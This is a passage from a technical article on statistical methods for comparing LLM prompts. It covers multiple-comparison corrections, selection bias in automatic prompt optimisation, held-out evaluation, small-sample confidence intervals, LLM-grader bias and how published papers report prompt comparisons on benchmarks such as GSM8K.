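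The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With four tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 4/1, the next by 4/2, then 4/3 and 4/4, and lowers any adjusted value that exceeds the one after it to match. A researcher screening 200 prompt variants for a shortlist can accept that one in twenty of those selected may be a false positive, because a retest will remove it. A paper that recommends one method needs the stricter guarantee, which limits the chance of any false positive at all. The standard proof for Benjamini-Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. Comparisons of all pairs generally don't meet this condition.

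Bonferroni and Holm guard against the worst possible relationship between the tests. Ten rewordings of one prompt may give nearly identical answers, so comparing each with a baseline nearly repeats the same test, yet Bonferroni still multiplies each p-value by ten. Resampling methods such as the Romano-Wolf procedure measure this overlap. A program draws questions at random with replacement, keeping all the prompts' answers to a question together, and recalculates the difference between each prompt's score and the baseline's. It subtracts the differences originally observed, so that the resampled ones centre on zero as if the prompts were equal, then divides each by its standard error and records the largest. An observed difference, also divided by its standard error, is significant if it exceeds that maximum in at least 95% of the resamples. The program then sets aside the significant differences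 and repeats the procedure on the rest.

This requires the result for every question, so the four p-values above are not enough. The gain over Bonferroni depends on how much the prompts overlap. When all pairs of ten equally correlated prompts are compared, Bonferroni requires a lead of 3.26 standard errors, only slightly more than the exact threshold of 3.16. The gain would be larger if some of the prompts were near-copies of each other.

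Based on simulations, Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Romano-Wolf for samples of at least 30 questions. It also recommends Shaffer's procedure, which uses the fact that if prompts A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both. Once one of the 45 pairs is found to differ, at most 36 can still be equal, so Shaffer's procedure multiplies the next p-value by 36, where Holm multiplies it by 44.

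Every correction for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs multiplies the required number of questions by about 2.14. On the full GSM8K with 8% discordant questions, the chance of detecting a true two-point difference falls from 73% to 24%. If the researcher plans only nine comparisons with a baseline, it falls only to 42%. Leaving out unnecessary comparisons can therefore recover more power than using a more sophisticated correction.

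### Which tests form a family

The corrections depend on how many tests count as one family, and statistics alone cannot determine that. A workable rule is to group the tests that could each support the same claim. If a significant gain on any of six benchmarks would be enough to claim that a method "improves reasoning", the six tests are one family. If the claim requires significant gains on all six, no correction is necessary, because a single false positive cannot produce the claim.

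Kotawala declares the families of comparisons before looking at the p-values. For a leaderboard of ten models, one family is the nine pairs of adjacent models and another is all 45 pairs. A researcher who defines the family after seeing the p-values can choose the one that keeps a favoured result significant.

The Gemini result shows how easily a correction can cover too few comparisons. Ali and colleagues corrected for the four tests they ran, but Gemini and Grok had the highest and lowest scores of five chatbots. Comparing the top with the bottom implicitly searches all ten pairs for the largest gap. A Bonferroni correction over those ten pairs would raise the p-value from 0.035 to about 0.35, so the published value of 0.104 may be too low.

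### Selection bias from picking the best

When many prompts are compared, the one with the highest score usually had good luck, so its score tends to overstate its true accuracy. This happens even without a significance test.

Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and a researcher tests each on 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of 2.83 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will average about 4.4 points (1.54 × 2.83) above the true accuracy.

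Prompts tested on the same questions have correlated errors, which reduces the bias. If the correlation is ρ, each error consists of a shared part, with a share ρ of the variance, and an individual part with the remaining 1 − ρ. The shared part raises or lowers all ten scores together and averages zero, so it does not affect which prompt wins. Only the individual part contributes:

bias = m_k × SE × √(1 − ρ)

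Here m_k is the average maximum of k standard normal draws. With ρ = 0.7, the bias is 1.54 × 2.83 × 0.55, or about 2.4 points.

| Equally good prompts tried | 200 questions, independent errors | 200 questions, correlation 0.7 | 1,319 questions, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 2.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 6.4 points | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
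| 100 | 7.1 points | 3.9 points | 1.5 points |

The same bias inflates the winning prompt's gain over a baseline, because the winner was selected for a score that may be partly luck and the baseline was not. Testing ten variants that are no better than the baseline on 200 questions can therefore produce a gain as large as those typically published. EmotionPrompt's selection of its best emotional stimulus carries the same risk.

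If the prompts differ in true accuracy, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for that part. If s is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and e is the standard deviation of their individual errors, then on average a share s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average prompt is real, and the rest is luck. In the example with correlation 0.7, e is 1.55 points. If s were also 1.55, the winner would lead the average prompt by about 3.4 points, and half of that lead would be real.

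### Why a held-out set repairs the estimate

It is reasonable to choose the prompt with the highest score, but it is a mistake to report that score as an estimate of the prompt's accuracy. Ordinary confidence intervals and p-values do not fix this problem, because they assume that the researcher chose the prompt before seeing the results.

A held-out set is a group of questions not used to choose the prompt. The researcher selects a prompt on other questions, stops changing it, and then scores it and the baseline on the held-out set. The luck that helped the winner during selection does not carry over, so the new estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. An ordinary McNemar test is valid again, and with only one comparison it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions, so researchers can use those to choose a prompt and keep the whole test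 set for the final comparison.

The examples used to choose a prompt have to be completely separate from those used to test it. In a diagnostic experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a prompt optimiser reached 95.3% accuracy when it received test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. A more common mistake is to score several finished prompts on the held-out set and report the best score, which reintroduces selection bias.

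When questions are scarce, researchers can split them in half repeatedly, each time choosing the best prompt on one half and scoring it on the other. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reporting the results of prompt searches, using the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, 11 models and two search methods. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. Much of that gap is not selection bias, because the reference value is close to the average accuracy of the shortlisted prompts. Its formula weights those prompts almost equally when accuracies are between 0 and 1. The split-half score is a fairer comparison, and the same-question score exceeded it by only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

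### How much optimised prompts shrink

Automatic prompt optimisation makes selection bias much worse because a program may try dozens of prompts on a very small set. GEPA, a widely used optimiser, has a language model read failed attempts and rewrite the prompt. It then returns the candidate with the best score on a validation set. *GEPA* (2025), the paper that introduced it, compares optimisers on separate test sets, but users who read only the optimiser's output see the validation score.

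Hu and Tang measured how far that score can be trusted. They ran GEPA five times per setting with a small Qwen model on GSM8K and two classification tasks, TREC (types of question) and Banking77 (requests from bank customers), and scored the resulting prompts on 600 unseen questions. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, but its score on the unseen questions rose by only 19.2. On Banking77, the validation score rose by 18.8 points and the score on unseen questions by 1.2, with a standard error of 1.7 for the latter gain. On GSM8K, where the model already scored 95%, the validation score rose by 6.2 points, or about one question out of 16, while the score on unseen questions fell by 0.9. With 256 validation questions, the gains on validation and unseen questions differed by at most 3 points.

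Part of the large real gain on TREC came from a poor starting prompt. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompt, the reported gain with 16 validation questions was another 25 points, but the real gain was 1.6 points.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) selected prompts with 24 validation tasks and tested them with 500 tasks on topics the optimiser had never seen. Other language models graded the agent's cited reports on a scale from 0 to 1. In three runs, the prompts gained 0.202, 0.290 and 0.147 on the validation tasks, but only 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112 on the test tasks. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap came from selection on a small, noisily graded sample rather than from memorisation. Nearly half of the first run's winning prompt was a list of facts copied from training examples, but the prompt gained only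 0.090 on the 24 training questions themselves, and its gain was no larger on the 12 from topics whose answers it had copied than on the other 12. With so few training questions, this evidence is suggestive rather than firm.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, provide the most instructive contrast. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA and a rival called SkillOpt each reported a gain of 6.0 points for the same DeepSeek model. SkillOpt had made 20 attempts on 50 questions, and its gain fell to 0.4 on the test questions. GEPA had fully scored only three candidates on 100 questions, and it kept 4.4 points. (GEPA's figures are for a composite score that also rewards correct formatting.)

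A simulation could have predicted the difference. Giummarra and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of the question-by-question differences, as if no candidate were better than the starting prompt, and recorded the largest gain among the simulated attempts. The median largest gain was 6.2 points under SkillOpt's conditions and 1.9 under GEPA's. The simulation treats the attempts as independent, so it probably overstates the gains that chance can produce.

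| Optimiser and task | Questions used to choose | Gain on those questions | Gain on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC (Hu and Tang) | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 (Hu and Tang) | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, TREC, restarted from a good prompt (Hu and Tang) | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| The same | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, research agent, first run (Lumer and colleagues) | 24 | 20.2 | 7.9 |
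| SkillOpt, MATH-500 (Giummarra and colleagues) | 50 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 (Giummarra and colleagues) | 100 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

All gains are in points out of 100. Gains do not necessarily shrink on held-out data. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) reports that agreement between prompts differed little between the 150 clinical notes used to refine them and 150 held-out notes, although this comparison did not measure accuracy.

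A small validation set can be enough for choosing between prompts. In Hu and Tang's longer GEPA runs, the real gain was no larger with 256 questions than with 16, because the smaller set left enough budget to try about ten times as many prompts. But with MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches a fixed pool of instructions, the larger set raised the real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points. With either optimiser, the final measurement needs a separate, large enough set of questions. In Hu and Tang's own rewriting loops, scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unseen questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points.

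Researchers who have already chosen the best prompt on the test set can still calculate how much gain selection alone would have produced. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, did this with a resampling method closely related to Romano-Wolf. On CivilComments, a test of detecting toxic comments about eight groups of people, they scored each prompt by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. The best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points over the starting prompt, but if none of the 36 had truly been better, the best would still have gained 2.7 points on average.

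The worst-group score is unusually noisy because each group has only a fraction of the questions. On the whole test of 3,584 comments, the best prompt gained 0.7 points, while chance would produce a gain of 0.8. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points in its worst group, compared with 1.4 expected from chance. The 3.8-point gain was significant (p = 0.014).

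### Reporting a ranking with its uncertainty

When a table ranks prompts from first to last, confidence intervals for the ranks show how much of that order the data support. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) constructs these intervals from paired tests with Holm's correction. A prompt's best possible rank is one plus the number of prompts that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of prompts minus the number that are significantly worse.

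If five prompts are tested on all of GSM8K and each pair has 8% discordant questions, the difference in accuracy between any two prompts has a standard error of 0.78 points.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Significantly better than | Interval for its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 82.0% | P4, P5 | 1 to 3 |
| P2 | 81.5% | P5 | 1 to 4 |
| P3 | 81.1% | P5 | 1 to 4 |
| P4 | 79.6% | none | 2 to 5 |
| P5 | 77.9% | none | 4 to 5 |

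P1 leads P4 by 2.4 points, with a raw p-value of 0.002 and a Holm-adjusted one of 0.014. P2 leads P4 by 1.9 points, with a raw p-value of 0.015 and an adjusted one of 0.09. The paper can therefore report that P1, P2 and P3 are tied for first place and that P5 is worse than all three. P4 is tied with P2 and P3 but not with P1, so the groups of tied prompts overlap, and a single line between "good" and "bad" prompts would misrepresent the results.

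These intervals are simultaneous, so the 95% confidence applies to all five containing the true ranks at once. A reader who cares about only one prompt needs to correct for its four comparisons instead of all ten, which can give a narrower interval. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the same distinction using confidence intervals for the differences, and *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes a Romano-Wolf version.

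Neuhof and Benjamini also show that the intervals depend on what counts as one observation. They ranked 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each of the 570,000 answers per model as independent, every model's rank was certain. When they treated the subjects as the sample, ranks overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. A claim about new subjects requires the second analysis.

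With so many answers, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore suggest testing whether one competitor leads by more than an indifference margin of, say, two points. For prompts, the margin could be the smallest gain that would justify a longer and more expensive prompt.

### The case against correction

Some statisticians reject these corrections altogether. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers should not adjust for multiple comparisons, because adjusting prevents some false positives but causes them to miss real effects. This is a serious problem in prompting research, where samples are already too small to detect differences of one to three points, and a correction for 45 pairs removes most of the remaining power.

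Critics also object that the choice of which comparisons to group into a family is arbitrary. Prompt A's lead over prompt B is the same whether or not the researcher also tested prompt C, yet testing C changes the adjusted p-value. Ten comparisons in one paper require a correction, but the same ten spread over ten papers would not. Another objection is that two different wordings are almost never exactly equal in accuracy, so the correction may guard against wrongly rejecting a null hypothesis that is hardly ever true.

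Correction does reduce power, but omitting it does not make a small sample more informative. Researchers can limit the loss by naming one main comparison in advance and calling the rest exploratory, or by screening prompts with Benjamini-Hochberg and then using new questions to confirm the ones that pass. The arbitrary choice of which comparisons form a family is a reason to declare the family beforehand and publish every raw p-value and discordant count, so that readers can apply a different correction. Even if null hypotheses are never exactly true, a significant result for two prompts that truly differ by a tenth of a point will be in the wrong direction almost half the time.

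The case against requiring significance is strongest when a team is choosing a prompt for its own use. The team has to use some prompt, and choosing the top scorer does little harm even if it is no better than the others. Hu and Tang tested this with programs that repeatedly rewrote a prompt. Some kept any rewrite with a higher score, while others kept a rewrite only if its improvement was significant on a McNemar test. On TREC, requiring significance reduced the final gain on unseen questions by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another, because the test rejected many rewrites that really were better. A published recommendation is different, because other people will spend resources adopting the method and will expect the reported gain.

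## Simulations of tests on small question sets

Most of the p-values and intervals described so far rely on the normal approximation, which treats the chance error in a score as following a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples, because the average of many independent results follows that curve closely. But many prompt comparisons use only 20, 50 or 100 questions, so researchers use simulations to test how well the approximation works at those sizes.

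### How a simulation checks a method

Real data alone can't show whether a confidence interval is reliable, because nobody knows a prompt's true accuracy, but in a simulation the researcher chooses it. For example, a program can set a prompt's true accuracy at 95%, randomly generate 20 answers that each have a 95% chance of being right, calculate a 95% confidence interval from them, and record whether the interval contains the true accuracy. After thousands of repetitions, the share of intervals that contain it is the method's coverage, which should be about 95%. To count false alarms, the program gives two prompts the same true accuracy and records how often the difference between their results is statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.05, this should happen about 5% of the time.

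The 20-question example is simple enough to calculate exactly. The normal-approximation interval contains the true accuracy in only 64% of samples, mainly because a prompt with 95% accuracy gets all 20 questions right in 36% of samples. In those samples, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%.

Simulations also have chance error. If a method's true coverage is 95%, an estimate from 2,000 repetitions will usually be within one point of that, and an estimate from 300 repetitions within 2.5 points.

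### Why the normal approximation gives narrow intervals

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%. For each one they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, which is a modest error.

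The errors are larger than this average when the true accuracy is near 0% or 100%. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 95%, an exact calculation gives a coverage of 88%. The interval's width depends on the observed score, so a lucky score also makes the interval too narrow. If the prompt gets 98 questions right, the estimated standard error is 1.4 points instead of the true 2.2, and the interval starts at 95.3%, just above the true accuracy.

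The number of wrong answers (or of right ones, if those are rarer) therefore matters more than the number of questions. A prompt with 95% accuracy produces about five wrong answers on 100 questions and about 66 on all of GSM8K, and 66 is enough for the approximation to work well. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a minimum sample size because it depends so much on context.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found the same pattern for programs that sort texts into categories, where the arithmetic is identical. With fewer than 50 cases and high accuracy, coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Even when the true accuracy was between 50 and 70%, coverage was often only about 92.5%.

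Normal-approximation intervals are least reliable when computed from a few runs of a single task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated agents that operate a computer, using realistic success rates, many of them close to 0% or 100%. With three attempts per task, the interval covered the true success rate only 25% of the time.

### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval avoids the collapse at 100% by working backwards from possible true accuracies. It keeps every accuracy for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that accuracy instead of from the observed score. With k right answers out of n and z = 1.96, the result is

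(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z × √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) / (n + z²)

The centre is roughly the score the prompt would have after two more right answers and two more wrong ones.

The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the researcher believes about the accuracy before seeing any answers. They use a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k right answers out of n, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many people wrongly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way.

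| Right answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 62.5% to 97.5% | 58.4% to 91.9% | 58.1% to 91.8% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Both alternatives kept close to their stated coverage at all four sample sizes. However, the main simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees that the Bayesian intervals have the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried accuracies that clustered around 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem faded as the number of questions grew.

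The proposed Bayesian method has a paired version for comparing two prompts, A and B, on the same questions. A program draws 10,000 combinations of A's accuracy, B's accuracy and the correlation between their results. It weights each combination by the probability, under that combination, of the observed counts of questions that both prompts, only A, only B or neither got right. The interval for the difference in accuracy is the middle 95% of the weighted differences. The same draws give the probability that A is better than B, which a p-value does not provide. When the simulated competitors were equally accurate, this method and the paired normal approximation had very similar coverage. When one was 3 or 8 percentage points behind, the Bayesian method was more reliable.

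### Where this agrees with Miller's advice

Miller bases standard errors on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* contradicts this approach less than its title suggests. Both papers recommend error bars, paired comparisons and an allowance for questions that come in groups. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller recommends at least 1,000. For prompt A's 1,075 right answers out of 1,319, the normal approximation gives an interval of 79.4% to 83.6%, and the Wilson method gives 79.3% to 83.5%.

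The two papers differ on small question sets, including the small parts of large benchmarks. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so error bars for a single subject need the small-sample methods. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small data sets. Of the methods they tried on grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every size.

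For a single score, the Wilson interval is as good as the normal approximation on large samples and much better on small ones, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation.

### Intervals and tests for 15 to 100 questions

Arawjo ran a broader set of simulations in September 2026 to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free Python package that analyses evaluation results. The artificial data covered accuracies from 2% to 98%, weak and strong correlations between competitors, and pairs in which nearly every discordant question favoured the same competitor. Arawjo also drew small random subsets of real language model results on benchmarks including GSM8K and MMLU, and treated the score on each full set as the true score.

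The table gives the coverage of intervals that should contain the truth 95% of the time.

| Interval | Artificial data, 15 questions | Artificial data, 100 questions | Real data, 15 questions | Real data, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score: normal approximation | 69.1% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 94.9% |
| One score: bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| One score: Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
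| Difference: bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| Difference: Bowyer's paired method | 98.6% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Difference: Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

The artificial data are harder partly because seven of the twelve accuracies used for single scores are at most 10% or at least 90%. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single score.

The bootstrap resamples the questions the way the Romano-Wolf procedure does and uses the middle 95% of the recalculated scores as the interval. It is popular because it needs no formula, but it can't produce any outcome missing from the sample. If a prompt gets all 20 questions right, it gets every resampled set right too, so the interval has zero width. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 questions and reports that none reached 95% coverage on paired right-or-wrong data, even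 at 100. This holds for the artificial data, but on the real data the ordinary bootstrap reached 95% at 80 to 100 questions.

Despite its low coverage, the ordinary bootstrap wrongly declared a difference only 2.3% of the time on the artificial paired data. When two prompts score the same on every question, its interval for their difference shrinks to zero. That interval contains the true difference if the prompts are equally good, but misses it if one is two points better. The bootstrap is therefore less reliable for estimating the size of a difference than for judging whether one exists.

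Some versions of the bootstrap have better coverage. Anglin adds one invented right answer and one invented wrong answer before resampling, which raised coverage to at least about 95%. As late as June 2026, evalstats used a smoothed bootstrap to compare prompts on scores other than right-or-wrong. In Arawjo's later simulations, this version maintained its coverage in such comparisons but gave wider intervals than the new defaults.

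**The Bonett-Price interval.** For the difference between two prompts, Arawjo recommends a small adjustment to the paired normal approximation. It adds one to each count of discordant questions and two to the total. If only A gets b questions right and only B gets c right, then

a′ = (b + 1)/(n + 2), b′ = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

interval = a′ − b′ ± 1.96 × √( (a′ + b′ − (a′ − b′)²) / (n + 2) )

If two prompts get exactly the same questions right on a 20-question test, the unadjusted interval has zero width, while the Bonett-Price interval runs from −12.6 to +12.6 points, so agreement on all 20 questions is weak evidence that the prompts are equally good.

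The exact McNemar test is too conservative on small samples because only a few p-values are possible. The mid-p version counts half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of more extreme ones. If A wins seven discordant questions and loses one, the exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. For the earlier example of 63 against 43, the mid-p value is about 0.053, close to the approximate test's 0.052. In Arawjo's artificial data, the mid-p test gave false positives 1.9% of the time on average and detected 33% of true differences. The standard test's rates were 1.0% and 28%.

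Most of those true differences were large. Arawjo set many of them at 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations, which is 8 or 16 percentage points for a prompt with 80% accuracy. If the better of the two tests misses two thirds of such differences on samples of up to 100 questions, it is unlikely to detect a gain of one to three points.

Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval to Bowyer's paired method because its lowest coverage in any artificial scenario was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for Bowyer's, and it gave fewer false alarms (1.2% against 2.3%). But both false-alarm rates are well below 5%, and Bowyer's method detected slightly more true differences (24% against 20%). Selection also biases the worst-case coverage figures downward. Each scenario had 300 repetitions, so the lowest of hundreds of results would be around 91% even if true coverage were 95% everywhere. On the real data, the two methods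 were practically tied on a measure that combines interval width and coverage.

The stronger objection is Arawjo's report that Bowyer's paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions, a range that Bowyer and colleagues did not simulate. The method probably deteriorates because more data narrow the plausible range of accuracies, so only a handful of the 10,000 random combinations fall inside it. The Bonett-Price interval does not have this problem and takes much less computing time.

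### Choosing among eight prompts

Arawjo also applies these methods to a real choice between prompts. Gemma 3, a small model with one billion parameters, sorted customer-support tickets into categories using eight prompts, including a bare instruction, a persona, two few-shot prompts and chain-of-thought. Arawjo ran all eight on 120 tickets and treated those results as the truth, then repeatedly drew 20 tickets at random to see what a user with a small test set would conclude.

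A user who picks the prompt with the highest score misses the true best one 43% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how much accuracy the user loses, which is little if the top two prompts are nearly equal. Error bars of one standard error, which many AI companies use, don't help, because they separated on only 0.1% of draws. In a separate post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo notes that such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time.

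A more careful user might calculate a 95% bootstrap interval for each of the 28 pairs, but these intervals contained the true difference on only 88% of draws. A popular refinement that corrects for bias and skew did worse, with 82% coverage, and it found a difference between truly tied prompts 12% of the time. When the ordinary bootstrap intervals were widened to allow for 28 comparisons, at least one still missed its true difference on about 90% of draws. With Bonett-Price intervals and the same correction, this happened on 0.6% of draws.

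The drawback of this reliability is that a test on 20 tickets supports almost no conclusions about which prompt is better. In the draw that Arawjo prints, the two few-shot prompts score 65% and the worst prompt scores 35%, but the Wilson intervals for those scores overlap, at 43% to 82% and 18% to 57%. The corrected comparisons ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of all draws.

With 80 tickets, the tests ruled out the worst prompt 97% of the time, along with about two of the other seven. They never ruled out the best prompt in 1,500 draws. A user can therefore safely drop the prompts that are ruled out, but 80 tickets are too few to identify the best of the five or so that remain.

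The result for 80 tickets is probably optimistic, because each draw uses two thirds of the 120 tickets that define the truth. If no ticket appears twice in a draw, the sampling error is about 0.58 times what it would be with 80 tickets from a much larger pool. With tickets from that larger pool, a rough calculation puts the chance of ruling out the worst prompt nearer 85% than 97%. The figures for 20 tickets are much less affected.

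### When a language model grades the answers

A program can grade GSM8K and MMLU, but researchers often use a language model to grade essays, summaries or advice. The grader's random mistakes partly cancel out over many answers, but a systematic preference does not. If the grader favours long answers and prompt A makes answers longer, A will score higher even if its answers are no better, and adding questions will make this false difference more statistically significant.

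Arawjo gives a real example that compares essay topics instead of prompts. Six language models graded 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and their average grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Trained human raters' average grades for the same essays did not differ significantly (p = 0.47). A check on a sample of essays would not have exposed the problem, because the models and humans were in what researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement".

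Higher agreement doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms either. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, false alarms peaked when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures. A plausible explanation is that even a small systematic bias is easy to detect when a grader has little random error.

A small sample of human grades can correct the bias in a model's grades. In this method, called prediction-powered inference, the researcher has people grade a random sample of answers, calculates the average of the human grade minus the model grade, and adds it to the model's average over all answers. The method also widens the confidence interval to reflect the uncertainty in the correction. With 30 human-graded essays per topic, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of essays,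 5% of the samples gave a significant result.

In this example, the model's grades still made 30 human grades per topic as informative as about 47 would be without them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) develops a related correction and likewise finds that a sufficiently accurate grader can make the estimate more precise than human grades alone.

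The same bias can hide a real improvement. Arawjo simulated a prompt with plain-writing rules that raised quality by 1.5 points out of 25 but shortened the answers. A grader that rewarded length scored its answers 0.08 points lower than the original prompt's. Correcting the scores with 15 human-graded answers per prompt gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

### What simulations cannot show

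Simulations test statistical methods under chosen conditions, so they cannot show whether chain-of-thought or role prompting improves real answers. Their results also depend on how closely the simulated data resemble real comparisons. Arawjo's benchmark data come from different models. Two prompts on one model may have fewer discordant questions, and the intervals are least reliable when there are few. The support-ticket example compares prompts, but with one small model on one task.

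Using a full benchmark score as the truth also carries over the benchmark's faults. If the answer key is wrong or the grader rejects a correct answer written as "$7.00", an interval can contain the full benchmark score 95% of the time and still misrepresent the model's ability.

A researcher who runs 20 questions five times each can't treat the results as 100 independent questions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* found that bootstrap intervals covered an agent's overall score 17% of the time when the program resampled only the repeated attempts, and 56% when it also resampled the task configurations. Coverage reached 95% only when it resampled the underlying scenarios as well. Arawjo's package offers intervals for repeated runs, but the paper leaves their validation to later work.

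The simulations also give each prompt either a fixed accuracy or a fixed set of recorded answers. None samples new wordings of a method's prompt, so the results apply to individual prompt variants, not to prompting methods as a whole.

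## How published papers report prompt comparisons

Most papers report accuracies without assessing whether the differences between them could be due to chance. Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers record how 445 benchmark papers from six large machine learning and language processing conferences handled their results. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores.

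That figure is approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement across all the survey's questions averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The count is also generous, because it includes papers that only print a standard error beside each score as well as those that run a paired test. The survey covers papers that introduce benchmarks, which mostly compare models, so it is only indirect evidence about papers on prompting. Card and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller sample from 2020, in which most papers reported no significance test on the test set.

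### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

NeurIPS, one of the six conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist when they submit a paper. One question is whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors may answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They should also explain which source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated the error bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. This last distinction matters because on 100 questions, the standard deviation of the question scores is ten times the standard error of their average.

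The checklist only requires disclosure, so authors may answer no if they give a reason, such as the cost of repeating the experiment. It also suits papers that train models better than papers that compare prompts, because its examples of variation include random initialization and the split between training and test data, but not the wording of a prompt. An author can satisfy it by reporting an error bar on each method's score, without testing the difference between two methods.

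### Three famous results on GSM8K

Readers can still test some published differences themselves. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so an accuracy reported to one decimal place is usually enough to recover the number of correct answers. The number of discordant questions, those answered correctly with only one of the two prompts, remains unknown, but readers can use the McNemar formula to calculate the largest number at which a lead would still be significant.

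The results below are dated. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only ten of those models had a GSM8K score, and GSM8K ranked 140th of 158 benchmarks on an index of how useful each one still is. But the comparisons below made the prompting methods famous, and their sizes are typical of the literature.

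*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) added the phrase "Let's think step by step" to questions for a version of GPT-3. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou et al., 2022) introduced APE, a program that searches for better prompts. APE found a longer phrase that asks the model to work the problem out step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang et al., 2023) used a similar search, called OPRO, with Google's PaLM 2-L. The best-known prompt OPRO found begins "Take a deep breath".

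| Prompts compared on GSM8K | Accuracies | Lead in questions | Unpaired p-value | Significant in a paired test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added phrase; "Let's think step by step" (Kojima) | 10.4%, 40.7% | 400 | below 0.001 | Always |
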